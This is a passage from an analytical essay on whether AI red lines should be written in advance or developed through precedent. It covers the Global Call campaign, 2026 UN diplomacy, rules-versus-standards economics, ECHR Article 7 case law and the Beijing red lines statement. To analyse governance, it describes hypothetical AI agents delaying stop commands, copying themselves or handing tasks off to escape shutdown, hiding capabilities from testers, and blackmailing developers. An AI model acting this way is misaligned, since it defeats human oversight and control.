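# Codifying AI red lines in advance or developing them through case-by-case precedent

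## What an AI red line is and who can give it meaning

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a prohibition that allows no exceptions. It may cover how people use an AI system, what the system itself does, or what it is able to do. Since 2025 campaigners, UN officials and some AI developers have asked governments to agree on such prohibitions. They have mostly proposed short phrases, and someone has to decide what those mean. Negotiators can write a full definition before anyone has to answer for a breach, or they can adopt a brief prohibition and leave courts, regulators and others to work out its content as cases arise. The choice affects who decides what a red line means and how early developers can know its meaning.

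### Uses and behaviours

An AI red line can prohibit a use, which restricts the people who deploy or operate a system, or a behaviour, which the system itself must avoid even when a user asks for it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell and eight other members of an expert council, illustrates both with surveillance. The European Union's restrictions on how people may use AI-based video surveillance are limits on use. A ban on improper spying through webcams by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools) would limit behaviour, and it would apply even where the spying helped with a legitimate request.

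The two kinds of red line call for different enforcement. Authorities typically punish a forbidden use after it happens, as they do with other human conduct. For forbidden AI behaviours, Russell and his colleagues expect some mixture of penalties afterwards and design requirements beforehand. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), takes a stricter view. It argues that developers must show before release that a system will stay within the line, because no fine can deter a behaviour that ends in irreversible loss of human control.

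### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The most prominent request for an agreement is the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Three organisations launched this public appeal on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the nonprofit The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley. The signatories at launch included more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations, according to the organisers' press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Those numbers have since grown to over 300 and over 90.

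The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, and to have them operational and robustly enforced, by the end of 2026. The organisers want any treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, verification mechanisms that outsiders can audit, and an independent body, appointed by the treaty's parties, to oversee implementation. But the last step they proposed for 2026 was only a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them.

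The campaign gives examples of possible red lines but says it endorses none in particular. Those on uses would bar states from handing nuclear launch authority to AI and bar anyone from using AI for mass surveillance. Those on behaviours cover helping with weapons of mass destruction, self-replicating without human authorisation, and systems that nobody can shut down once humans lose control. The campaign says definitions will have to come out of "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". Leaving them open was probably a sensible way to gather signatures from people who would have argued over the wording, but the red lines still have to be drafted.

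The examples vary widely in precision. The nuclear one is almost precise enough for a lawyer to apply. The one on cyberattacks covers agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them, so applying it would require measuring both speeds. Proposals on self-replication differ in what they forbid. The World Economic Forum group would forbid a system to copy itself autonomously, while the Global Call's organisers would forbid anyone to develop a system *capable* of copying itself without authorisation. A model that could replicate but never has would violate only the second wording. Capabilities are in effect a third object of prohibition, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) names them alongside applications and behaviours.

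The organisers report that participants in six workshops, held in five countries, repeatedly identified the same six areas of risk, including loss of control. This is limited evidence of convergence, because people who attend a workshop on red lines tend to favour them and no participant had to accept a text.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, governments had apparently not agreed on a general text defining AI red lines, and the public record shows no negotiations under way. The Global Call's organisers point to two narrower commitments. In a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, backed a prohibition on social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024, the United States and China reached an understanding that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Neither commitment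 defines when people have lost control of an AI agent.

The organisers had hoped that the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, would produce an outcome document with clear and verifiable red lines. More than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states attended. *Dialogue as Governance* (Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reviewed the participants' statements and found little shared ground on principles. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on international human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. The recurring theme was access to the technology. The Dialogue meets next in May 2027, after the Global Call's deadline.

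In *HRC63*, his September address to the Human Rights Council, UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk (2026) called on the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to come together around "agreed red lines" with independent verification. He came closest to defining them when he said that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful". Two weeks later, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

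The obstacle was clear on 23 September, when the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Joris de Mooij's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) records the reply of the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". AI was already getting attention. In the General Assembly that week, 128 of 194 speakers raised it, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

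In November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders signed the Paris Call, a joint declaration on AI safety and security. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, closed a summit in Barbados by asking states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wanted states to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and should work toward that framework under independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His request suggests that states did not yet have a draft.

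In December, commentators were still calling for basic international rules on AI. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, wants Britain to use its presidency of the G20 group of major economies to secure guardrails against loss of control over AI, and thinks it needs the support of both the US and China. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, asks what the limits are, how anyone would measure them and who would monitor compliance.

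### One phrase, ten minutes

The phrase "loss of meaningful human control" draws the widest support because people who fear quite different catastrophes can all agree to forbid it. But it gives the least guidance when someone has to apply it to a particular case.

Suppose a treaty prohibits loss of meaningful human control over an AI system and contains no further definition. A company has an AI agent moving customer records between two data centres. At 14:00 an engineer sends a stop command. The agent carries on until 14:10 and then halts. An adjudicator would have to answer at least these questions:

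- Did the command reach the agent? A message that sat in a queue while the agent waited for a slow program looks like an ordinary engineering fault.
- If the agent did process the command, why did it continue, and does the reason matter? Stopping halfway might have corrupted the records. The agent might also have put finishing its task above the instruction. The logs may not show which.
- Whose control counts? The engineer lost it, but a colleague who could have revoked the agent's passwords or cut the power may have had it throughout.
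- How long is too long? Ten minutes is a short overrun for a person copying files. Software can take thousands of actions in that time.
- Can control be "lost" if it comes back?
- Does there have to be harm? The agent may have done nothing in those ten minutes except its assigned work.
- What makes control "meaningful"? An engineer with a working stop button who cannot tell what the agent is doing has control of a rather thin kind.
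- Who crossed the line, and when? The candidates include the company that ran the agent and the developer that trained the model. The breach might date from training, from release or from 14:00.
- What proof is enough? The company and the developer probably hold all of it.

Two careful adjudicators could reach opposite results here without misreading the words. One might ask whether any human could have stopped the agent, and find no breach because someone could have used the power switch. The other might ask whether the agent obeyed, and find a breach within seconds of 14:00.

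Slightly better drafting shifts the difficulty but does not remove it. The closest example in the Global Call for AI Red Lines is a "termination principle", which would prohibit developing systems that nobody can immediately terminate if meaningful human control over them is lost. The word "immediately" helps with the ten minutes. Under this wording, the developer commits the breach by developing such a system. The organisers took the idea from the 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI, which they describe as imposing a duty to shut a system down once nobody can ensure meaningful human control. Under that duty, the party at fault is more likely to be the operator who failed to shut the system down. Both versions depend on "meaningful human control", which neither explains.

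*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* proposes identifying conduct that is definitely acceptable and conduct that is definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them until the remaining doubt is negligible. An agent that halts within a second of the command would be clearly acceptable, and one that copies itself to another server to avoid the command would be clearly unacceptable. The ten-minute agent falls somewhere between, and case studies of queues, half-finished transfers and power switches might settle whether it is acceptable.

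How well the method works depends on the phrase. The essay tentatively defines "power-seeking" roughly as an action that leaves the system substantially more able to achieve goals in future. This seems to cover an agent that rents extra computing power for a user's innocent project, which is the kind of case the essay raises as a difficulty. Its fallback is to list special cases. Russell and his colleagues concede a similar problem with advice on weapons of mass destruction, because what counts as effective advice depends on the asker's intent and background knowledge.

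### Two methods and the mixtures between them

Codification in advance means writing the detailed definition into the agreement before any case arises. The definition for the stop command might read, "an agent must cease all external actions within thirty seconds of an authenticated stop signal." Lawyers call such a provision a rule because its content is fixed before people act. Anyone with the logs and a clock could apply it, but it would also allow an agent to spend twenty-nine seconds deleting a hospital's records before stopping.

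Incremental elaboration means adopting a general prohibition and adding the detail later, through decisions, guidance or practice. "Operators must maintain meaningful human control" is a standard, which means that someone decides what it requires when judging the act afterwards. A standard can handle the hospital case easily, but under a standard the company in the ten-minute case could not have known beforehand whether it was complying. Rules generally take more effort to write than standards but less to apply, a trade-off that economists of law have studied closely.

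A standard can become more rule-like with use, usually through precedent, which is an earlier decision that later decision-makers treat as a reason to decide the same way. If the first adjudicator holds that a ten-minute overrun is a loss of control, a developer whose agent overran by eleven minutes knows roughly what to expect, and one whose agent overran by two can argue that its case is different. This process requires an interpretive body, meaning any court, commission, committee or regulator with authority to say what a prohibition means. Without one, people could offer opinions on the ten-minute case, but nobody could issue a ruling for later cases to follow.

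Most workable designs would probably mix the two methods. Negotiators could state a general prohibition and list acts that always breach it. They could put the thirty-second limit in an annex and let a commission change the number. They could define only the clear core, such as self-copying to escape shutdown, and leave the rest to judgment. Or they could write everything down and set a date for review, which Fauchet would favour because he expects any standard agreed today to need revisiting within a year or two. The Global Call's three pillars also mix the methods. The clear list of prohibitions points toward codification, but the independent body could interpret that list if "oversee implementation" includes the power to do so, which the organisers leave open.

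### Who may fill the gap

Negotiators settle what a red line means by bargaining over the text before anyone signs, but only for situations they foresee. Courts and tribunals settle it when they decide disputes, and their reasons may guide later cases. A treaty commission of states' representatives can answer questions about the text after it has entered into force, without waiting for a dispute. Regulators issue guidelines and bring enforcement cases under domestic law, as European Union regulators do for the practices the AI Act bans.

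Developers set danger thresholds in their own safety policies and decide whether a model has reached one. The Global Call's organisers treat these policies as red lines already in operation. They quote OpenAI's commitment to halt further development of models above a critical level of cyberattack capability until it has specified adequate safeguards, but add that the companies' definitions need harmonising and strengthening. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed that developers agree on common capability limits. Türk, however, wrote in an open letter of 14 September that no single company should choose "which risks the world must accept", as Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reported.

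States give a red line meaning when they respond to an incident by protesting, letting it pass or striking a deal, and other states come to treat that response as normal. This may be the most likely way for a red line to gain meaning. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the United States and China had already reached a narrow deal on AI incidents by the autumn of 2026, while the UN's universal processes were still at an early stage. Developers can apply their own thresholds, and governments can respond to incidents, without waiting for a treaty.

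## Rules written first or standards filled in later: costs, errors and fair notice

A rule requiring a stop command to be obeyed within thirty seconds and a standard requiring a duty holder to "maintain meaningful human control" might produce the same result in most cases, but they differ in when somebody works out what the law requires and who pays for that work. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave the standard economic account of this difference in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992).

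Lawmakers must investigate before they write a rule. For the stop command, they would need to know how quickly agents can halt safely, what damage they can do in the meantime and what faster halting would cost. Lawmakers who write a standard can skip this work, but every company that wants to comply must then predict what an adjudicator would decide, and the adjudicator must eventually investigate anyway. The work of writing a rule is done once, while the work of interpreting a standard recurs with every decision, so a rule is the better choice when the conduct is common. A standard is better for rare conduct, because lawmakers would otherwise have to settle questions that hardly anyone will ask.

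Kaplow's second point is that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires, so their conduct tends to reflect existing rules more than standards whose content will be decided later. A company unsure what "meaningful" demands may spend far too much on caution, or it may risk a violation. This effect on behaviour matters more for red lines than for most laws, because supporters of red lines want nobody to cross them even once.

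Rules are often criticized for catching harmless acts and missing harmful ones. Kaplow treats this problem as largely separate from the choice between rules and standards, because it depends on how simple or complex a law is. In the earlier hospital example, the thirty-second limit fails because it is simple. Drafters could add a ban on deleting data after a stop signal and still have a rule. A standard can also be crude if adjudicators consider only whether the agent eventually stopped. But each extra clause makes a rule harder to write and understand, and drafters can add clauses only for dangers they have thought of. AI regularly surprises its makers, so the second limit is probably the tighter one.

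Precedent changes the comparison because, after the first ruling, anyone in the same situation can look up the result as easily as if it were a rule. The public pays for the investigation only if a case arises, and the adjudicator has real facts to work with. But the ruling comes too late to guide whoever acted first.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that writing a rule costs 100 and each company then spends 2 to find out what it requires. Under a standard, each company would spend 12 instead. If rulings set precedents, the first ruling costs 30, and each company that decides after it spends only 2.

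For *n* decisions, the rule costs 100 + 2*n*. The standard without precedent costs 12*n*, a slight underestimate because it leaves out adjudication. Under the standard with precedent, the first company spends 12, the ruling costs 30 and the remaining *n* − 1 companies spend 2 each, for a total of 42 + 2(*n* − 1), or 40 + 2*n*.

| Decisions (*n*) | Rule | Standard without precedent | Standard with precedent |
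|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 112 | 72 | 52 |
| 30 | 160 | 360 | 100 |

The rule is the most expensive choice for six decisions. It costs the same as the standard without precedent at ten decisions and less than half as much at thirty. The standard with precedent costs 60 less than the rule at any number of decisions, because each decision after the first costs 2 under both.

That lead depends on the generous assumptions that the first ruling settles the question for every other company and that it comes promptly. If the adjudicator holds only that ten minutes was too long for this agent moving these records, a company whose agent controls a chemical plant will still need expensive advice. If *k* companies have to decide before the ruling, the total becomes 30 + 10*k* + 2*n*, and precedent's lead over the rule shrinks to 70 − 10*k*, which reaches zero at seven companies. If only six decisions will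 ever arise, a slow court could rule after the last of them.

The example also leaves out harm. Suppose that leaving the first case undefined adds an expected harm of *H*, because a company does something that a written rule would have stopped. The standard with precedent then costs 40 + 2*n* + *H*, and the rule is cheaper whenever *H* exceeds 60, regardless of the number of decisions. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 6,000 cancels precedent's advantage, and the same chance of losing 10,000 puts the rule ahead by 40. If the harm is irreversible, *H* might be far larger than every other figure in the table.

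This is a strong argument for writing red lines in advance, but *H* covers only the harm that the rule would have prevented. If drafters put the line in the wrong place, they spend their 100 and the harm still happens. So the case for codification depends on whether negotiators can describe the first serious breach before it happens. They probably can for an agent that copies itself to avoid shutdown, which people have discussed for years, but they are much less likely to do so for a failure that nobody has yet imagined.

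### How many decisions a rule will govern

Here *n* counts only the decisions people make before the rule goes out of date. Fast technical change therefore weakens the case for a rule even when the conduct is common. A thirty-second limit might suit agents that need a minute to do anything serious but be useless two years later, when agents need only a second.

Suppose companies make six relevant decisions a year. A rule that lasts one year governs six decisions and costs 112, compared with 72 for the standard without precedent. A rule that lasts two years governs twelve and costs 124, compared with 144. Fauchet guessed that any AI standard would need revisiting within a year or two, so either option could cost less. Rewriting the rule every year for five years would cost 560. Precedents also go stale, but the five-year total would be only 260 even if an adjudicator had to make a fresh first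 ruling each year.

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and each makes few decisions that a red line on capabilities would govern, such as whether to train or release a particular system. A red line on use would reach a far larger group. A ban on AI mass surveillance, for example, would apply to police forces, employers, landlords and shops, which together could face thousands of decisions a year. This difference in frequency is a reason to define forbidden surveillance in detail and leave dangerous capabilities to case-by-case judgment. But a single undefined case could do the most damage where dangerous capabilities are involved, which is a reason to define those in advance too.

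### What a regulator can learn by waiting

Kaplow compares rules and standards by who pays to gather information. But a regulator cannot simply buy all the information it needs. For example, a developer knows what it would cost to make its agents stop faster, and it has reasons to exaggerate. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that learns such costs by letting firms act first.

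Their example is the capital that banks hold against losses. Each bank can hold a high or a low level. A high level makes the whole banking system safer, but for some banks the cost exceeds the benefit to everyone else. Only the bank knows whether its cost is that high, yet the regulator must set one requirement for all. Under a rule, the regulator sets the requirement before the banks choose, using its best guess about how many have low costs. Under a standard, the banks choose first. The regulator then infers from their choices how many have low costs and sets the requirement, and banks that guessed wrong pay to adjust.

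In one version of the model, high capital brings a public benefit of 0.5 per bank and costs low-cost banks 0.1 and high-cost banks 1. The cost of adjusting is 0.05, and the regulator has no information about what share of banks have low costs. Its best rule is to require nothing extra, which yields a net gain of zero. The standard yields an average gain of 0.076 per bank, even though low-cost banks turn out to have done too much 55% of the time and high-cost banks too little the other 45%. When the regulator starts with a better estimate of the shares, the gain from waiting falls to 0.046. If adjusting costs more than a low-cost bank would pay to comply, banks' actions no longer reveal their costs, and the standard loses its advantage.

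All this assumes many small banks, none of which can affect the outcome alone. With one large firm, the regulator can't learn the firm's costs from its choice. If the regulator responded to a cheap choice by demanding little, a low-cost firm would choose the cheap option to pass as a high-cost one. If the regulator responded by demanding the expensive option, the firm would choose that option at once, whatever its costs, to avoid paying for the change later. (This result holds when the firm has only two options; Kotowski and colleagues note that a finer range of choices can let the regulator learn from the choice again.) When adjustment costs are high, the firm picks the cheap option because it knows the regulator will not insist on such an expensive change, and a rule set in advance would have served the regulator better. At intermediate adjustment costs, however, a standard can still beat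 a rule even with a single firm.

Frontier AI looks more like the case of one large firm than the case of many small ones. A developer that expected a standard on stop commands could build its agents around a design that is slow to interrupt, then tell the regulator that a thirty-second limit would mean retraining its models from scratch, which by then might be true. Expectations can also work in the public's favour. Kotowski and colleagues observe that banks which expect a ban on an activity will avoid it, which makes a ban more likely. Similarly, if no developer has come to depend on agents that copy themselves, a regulator can prohibit self-copying with little disruption.

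Their model also supports a mixed approach, in which the regulator bans the worst options at the start and decides the rest after seeing what firms do. For the stop command, a treaty could ban agents that have no working stop function and set the permitted delay once operators have some experience. That division seems sensible, but the model supports it only loosely because it assumes that the regulator knows how much the public gains from greater care. Kotowski and colleagues admit that this would be hard to estimate for bank capital, and loss of control over AI has no comparable record to estimate from. The regulator in the model also weighs costs against benefits, which supporters of red lines want to rule out. But even an absolute prohibition needs a boundary, and negotiators choosing between a delay of ten seconds and one of thirty would certainly face arguments about compliance costs.

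### Punishing the first offender

Defining an offence after the act can also be unfair to the first person judged by the definition. Most legal systems accept that nobody should be punished for an act that was not an offence when they did it, a principle known as *nullum crimen sine lege* ("no crime without law"). Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights contains this principle, and states may not suspend the article even in war. It also requires the law to define offences clearly and forbids courts to extend an offence by analogy to the disadvantage of the accused.

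Article 7 concerns criminal punishment. It would not stop a treaty commission from telling a state that it had breached an AI red line, but it would matter once a European state enforced the red line against a developer in its own courts. Calling the penalty an administrative fine might not prevent Article 7 from applying. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) says the Court considers the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as the label. The Court's registry prepares the guide, which does not bind the judges. The Court has found violations in favour of companies as well as individuals.

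Taken strictly, the principle seems to bar courts from developing any criminal prohibition case by case, since the first defendant always learns its exact meaning too late. The best-known reply is the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of S.W. v. the United Kingdom* (1995). An English jury convicted S.W. of having raped his wife on 18 September 1990. English courts had long accepted that a husband could not commit this crime against his wife, an idea from a treatise by the judge Matthew Hale, published in 1736. From 1949 they had recognised more and more exceptions, for instance where a court had ordered the couple to separate. In March 1991, after S.W.'s act but before his trial, the Court of Appeal declared in another man's case that the immunity no longer existed. S.W. argued that the judges had created his crime retrospectively.

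The Court unanimously rejected his complaint. The judges reasoned that courts will have to resolve doubtful points and adapt a provision to changing circumstances, however clearly lawmakers draft it. Article 7 therefore allows "gradual clarification of the rules of criminal liability through judicial interpretation", provided the result is consistent with the essence of the offence and people could reasonably have foreseen it. The English courts had been narrowing the immunity for decades, and its removal had become foreseeable. The Court added that the debasing character of rape was so obvious that convicting S.W. could not be called arbitrary.

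The reasoning is open to question, though few people would regret the outcome. The day before S.W.'s act, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had provisionally proposed abolishing the immunity. S.W. pointed out that the Law Commission had expected Parliament to make the change. That November, one English judge held that the immunity had gone. Two weeks later another held that it survived, saying that the criminal law should be clear enough for a man to "know where he stands". The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined such complaints before the Court did, had found no violation by eleven votes to six. According to a dissenting opinion reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, S.W. could not have foreseen the change even with a lawyer's help. Another member agreed with the result but thought the change too fundamental to count as clarification.

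If English judges disagreed about the law that autumn, S.W. could hardly have known what it was. At most, a lawyer could have told him that he ran a serious risk of conviction, and the Court seems to have treated that as enough. In later cases, the Court has similarly asked whether the accused could have foreseen that he *risked* conviction. This makes the test fairly easy for states to pass. *The European Court of Human Rights and the Principle of Foreseeability* (Truu, 2022) reviews more than a hundred of the Court's judgments and decisions and reports that the Court found no violation in most of them.

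### A wholly new AI behaviour

Suppose a country makes it a crime for an operator to lose "meaningful human control" over an AI agent, but doesn't define that term. One operator's agent obeys every stop command at once, but before each command it has arranged for another company's agent to continue its task, so stopping the agent doesn't stop the task. The agent has not copied itself or disobeyed anyone, and no court has heard such a case. Could a court convict the operator?

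The prosecutor can draw several arguments from the Court's case law. A lack of precedents does not by itself make a conviction unforeseeable. When a court interprets an offence for the first time, its reading normally counts as foreseeable if it is consistent with the essence of the offence. On that basis, the Court accepted the first conviction for genocide under a provision of the German criminal code. The Court also expects professionals to take special care in assessing the legal risks of their work. It once held that a supermarket manager, with proper advice, should have realised that he risked prosecution for selling certain products that counted as medicines, and a company that operates advanced AI agents can afford at least as much legal advice.

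The AI case is easier than S.W.'s in one respect. He complained that the courts had adapted the law to a change in social attitudes rather than to a new kind of conduct. In the AI case the conduct is new, and applying an old prohibition to it is ordinary judicial work, as long as the conduct fits the original idea of the offence.

But the original idea is hard to identify. The essence of rape was clear before 1990, and the dispute was about whether husbands were exempt. "Loss of meaningful human control" has no such settled core. A court that looked for disobedience would acquit the operator, while one that asked whether humans could stop the activity would convict. S.W. could also look back over forty years of decisions moving in one direction, whereas the operator has none. The Court tolerates doubt at the edges of an offence if the law is clear in the large majority of cases, but a new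 red line would have no past cases by which to judge that. The Court has found violations where judges relied on overly vague concepts, where national courts had given conflicting readings, and where the case law had settled only after the defendant acted.

A further obstacle is factual. The test under Article 7 is whether the operator could foresee how courts would read the law, but an operator that understood the law perfectly may not have known that its agent was making such arrangements. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, punishment generally requires a mental link between the offender and the offence, though the Court allows some presumptions of liability. A prosecutor would probably have to show that the operator knew of the behaviour or should have looked for it.

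So the reply in S.W. would probably cover a new form of conduct already recognisable as forbidden, such as an agent that copies itself to a satellite to escape shutdown. It would not reliably cover the agent that hands over its task. The ten-minute overrun discussed earlier is also doubtful, because the operator could not have known whether ten minutes crossed the line. A country could reduce the unfairness by letting its courts announce the rule's meaning in the first case and punish only later offenders, but this would weaken deterrence in the first case, which is the one that produces *H* in the worked example. An order to switch off the agent might not count as punishment at all.

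### Why states sign vague treaties

States often choose vague terms despite their drawbacks, and the economic idea of an incomplete contract helps explain why. An incomplete contract does not settle what happens in every situation, and all real contracts are incomplete to some degree. The parties cannot foresee everything, and bargaining over an unlikely event may take more effort than it is worth. Some terms would also be pointless because no outsider could check the facts. For example, a clause that depended on why an agent ignored a stop command would achieve little if the logs did not show the reason.

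Governments also have political motives for choosing vague terms. One state may believe that "meaningful human control" requires a person to approve each important action, and another that a working off switch is enough. Both can sign a treaty that uses the phrase, but if they tried to define it, they would discover their disagreement and might end up with no treaty. Each may also expect to get a more favorable definition later. A country with leading AI companies can hope that its industry's practice will become the norm, while a country without them may put more faith in a future tribunal. A government that does not know whether it will someday accuse others or have to defend itself may prefer wording that leaves room for both.

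The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons uses a precise rule for one term and an open standard for another. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. It forbids all other parties to "manufacture" nuclear weapons but never defines the word. The date was easy to agree on because everyone knew which five countries it would cover. Defining "manufacture" would have meant specifying how far a state could go with research, enrichment and components before it violated the treaty. The US official William Foster told senators in 1968 that a comprehensive definition was not yet possible, and gave them examples.

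An incomplete contract leaves open who will fill its gaps. If a treaty gives an outside body that power, a state that signs a vague phrase agrees in advance to definitions it has not seen. The American objection to global governance of AI suggests that at least one essential party would not accept this. If the treaty gives nobody that power, each state interprets the phrase for itself, and no state has to follow another's interpretation. This is the standard without precedent, under which every party pays 12 every time and may still reach a different answer from the others. States that accepted a phrase because it was vague would have good reason to deny the Global Call's proposed independent body the power to define it.

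## Writing the full definition into the agreement

States that do not want an outside body to define a red line can write the definition themselves. Negotiators then have to finish the costly investigation in Kaplow's account before the first case arises. They have to choose what conduct to forbid, settle on a test and a way to measure the result, bargain over the text, persuade enough governments to ratify it, and agree on how to change it later.

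### From a phrase to a test

Negotiators who want to forbid AI systems that can copy themselves without permission first have to define "copy". A smaller model trained to imitate the original might count, and so might a duplicate on a server the operator already rents.

The drafters then need a test. For example, the treaty could give each new model 100 attempts to install a working copy of itself on a second machine in a sealed network, and treat a single success as crossing the line. One hundred failures would not prove much, because a model with a 3% chance of success per attempt would still fail every time in about one test out of twenty. To rule out a success rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row. The prohibition is absolute but the test yields only probabilities, so the drafters have to decide how much doubt to accept. They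 also have to specify which tools the model gets and who runs the test.

Even a finished treaty text binds nobody until enough states ratify it. Negotiators spent twelve years on the Chemical Weapons Convention and completed the draft in September 1992. The convention took effect in April 1997, 180 days after the 65th ratification.

### The Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced an early argument for defining red lines in advance. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which participants agreed in Beijing that March, proposes five. The first forbids systems that can copy or improve themselves without a person's explicit approval and help. Another forbids systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own and cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.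 Two more forbid systems from taking actions that unduly increase their power and influence, and from substantially helping people design weapons of mass destruction. The fifth forbids systems that can consistently mislead designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other four. This matters for testing because a model that can hide its abilities could pass every test.

The signatories want methods for testing these lines to be ready before there is a meaningful risk that a system will cross one. If the tests come later, people may learn that a model can copy itself only after it has done so.

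They also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will stay within the lines, for example through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This would help with the ten-minute overrun, where the logs may not show why the agent carried on, because missing evidence would count against the developer. But someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough. One regulator might accept 100 failed attempts at self-copying, while another might require 3,000.

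The statement itself is far from a codified text. "Unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are standards, and the signatories left the list open so they could add to it at later meetings.

### Researchers' doubts

Some of the people who build AI systems doubt that anyone can draw red lines well in advance. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. The interviews covered AI that automates AI research, which the first Beijing red line would restrict. Eleven participants were current or former researchers at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits.

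The 25 were split over whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw practical problems. Indifference does not explain these doubts, since 20 of them named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

One problem was how to specify a red line. A forecaster argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it matches the danger that prompted it. For instance, a treaty could forbid models that score above 90% on a benchmark of research tasks, but a model might reach that score without being able to run a research programme. Another problem was verification. Almost any software tool that improves other software could count as AI improving AI, and some participants thought that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance.

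The third was timing. A former frontier-company researcher warned that lines drawn too early could hold back beneficial work, while lines drawn too late would be useless when people needed them. A current frontier-company researcher expected that AI might reach any threshold chosen now without much happening, in which case a ban would have blocked progress for nothing. This worry has some precedent. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. A treaty with a red line just above GPT-2's capabilities would have banned GPT-3 the following year, probably to little benefit.

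Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds. They suggested, for example, that companies report how far they have automated their own research. These reports could show negotiators where to set a red line, but they would not stop a dangerous project.

The study is better evidence of what researchers object to than of how common those objections are. Only 14% of those invited took part, and the sample was not random. Field and colleagues describe the group as split in one passage and as sceptical in another. Their interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments, which is closer to an alarm than an absolute prohibition.

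The objection about timing does not rule out all of the Beijing proposal. Researchers can develop tests for self-copying now, and governments could choose the score that triggers a ban once they have seen results from real models. The specification problem is harder to avoid, because a test designed before anyone has seen the danger may measure the wrong thing.

### Thirteen years in Geneva

Negotiations may take so long that a definition comes too late, whatever timing the negotiators would have chosen. States discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, in Geneva for 13 years before deciding on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules. They gave themselves two years to produce a text and have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

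All 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had to agree. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that most favoured a binding agreement, but the United States, Russia and other countries that have the technology were reluctant to accept limits. Some governments objected even to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the next stage should work out which weapons states can forbid under international humanitarian law and which they can regulate. So after 13 years, the parties have yet to decide which conduct to prohibit. If they finish on schedule, the text will be ready 15 years after the talks began, and any ratification would come later.

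The Geneva talks were limited to autonomous weapons from the start, but this did not help much because the states with the most to give up could block any decision. Negotiating about something narrower than AI as a whole is common advice. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) recommends separate agreements on discrete problems because a smaller subject gives countries less to bargain over, and it offers autonomous weapons as a suitable example.

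Detailed codification can go faster. Governments adopted a general convention on protecting the ozone layer in March 1985, and by September 1987 they had signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which named chemicals and set percentages and dates for cutting them. But the negotiators could identify the substances and measure them in tonnes, while a treaty on "power-seeking" AI would have no comparable unit.

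### Repairing the chemical weapons lists

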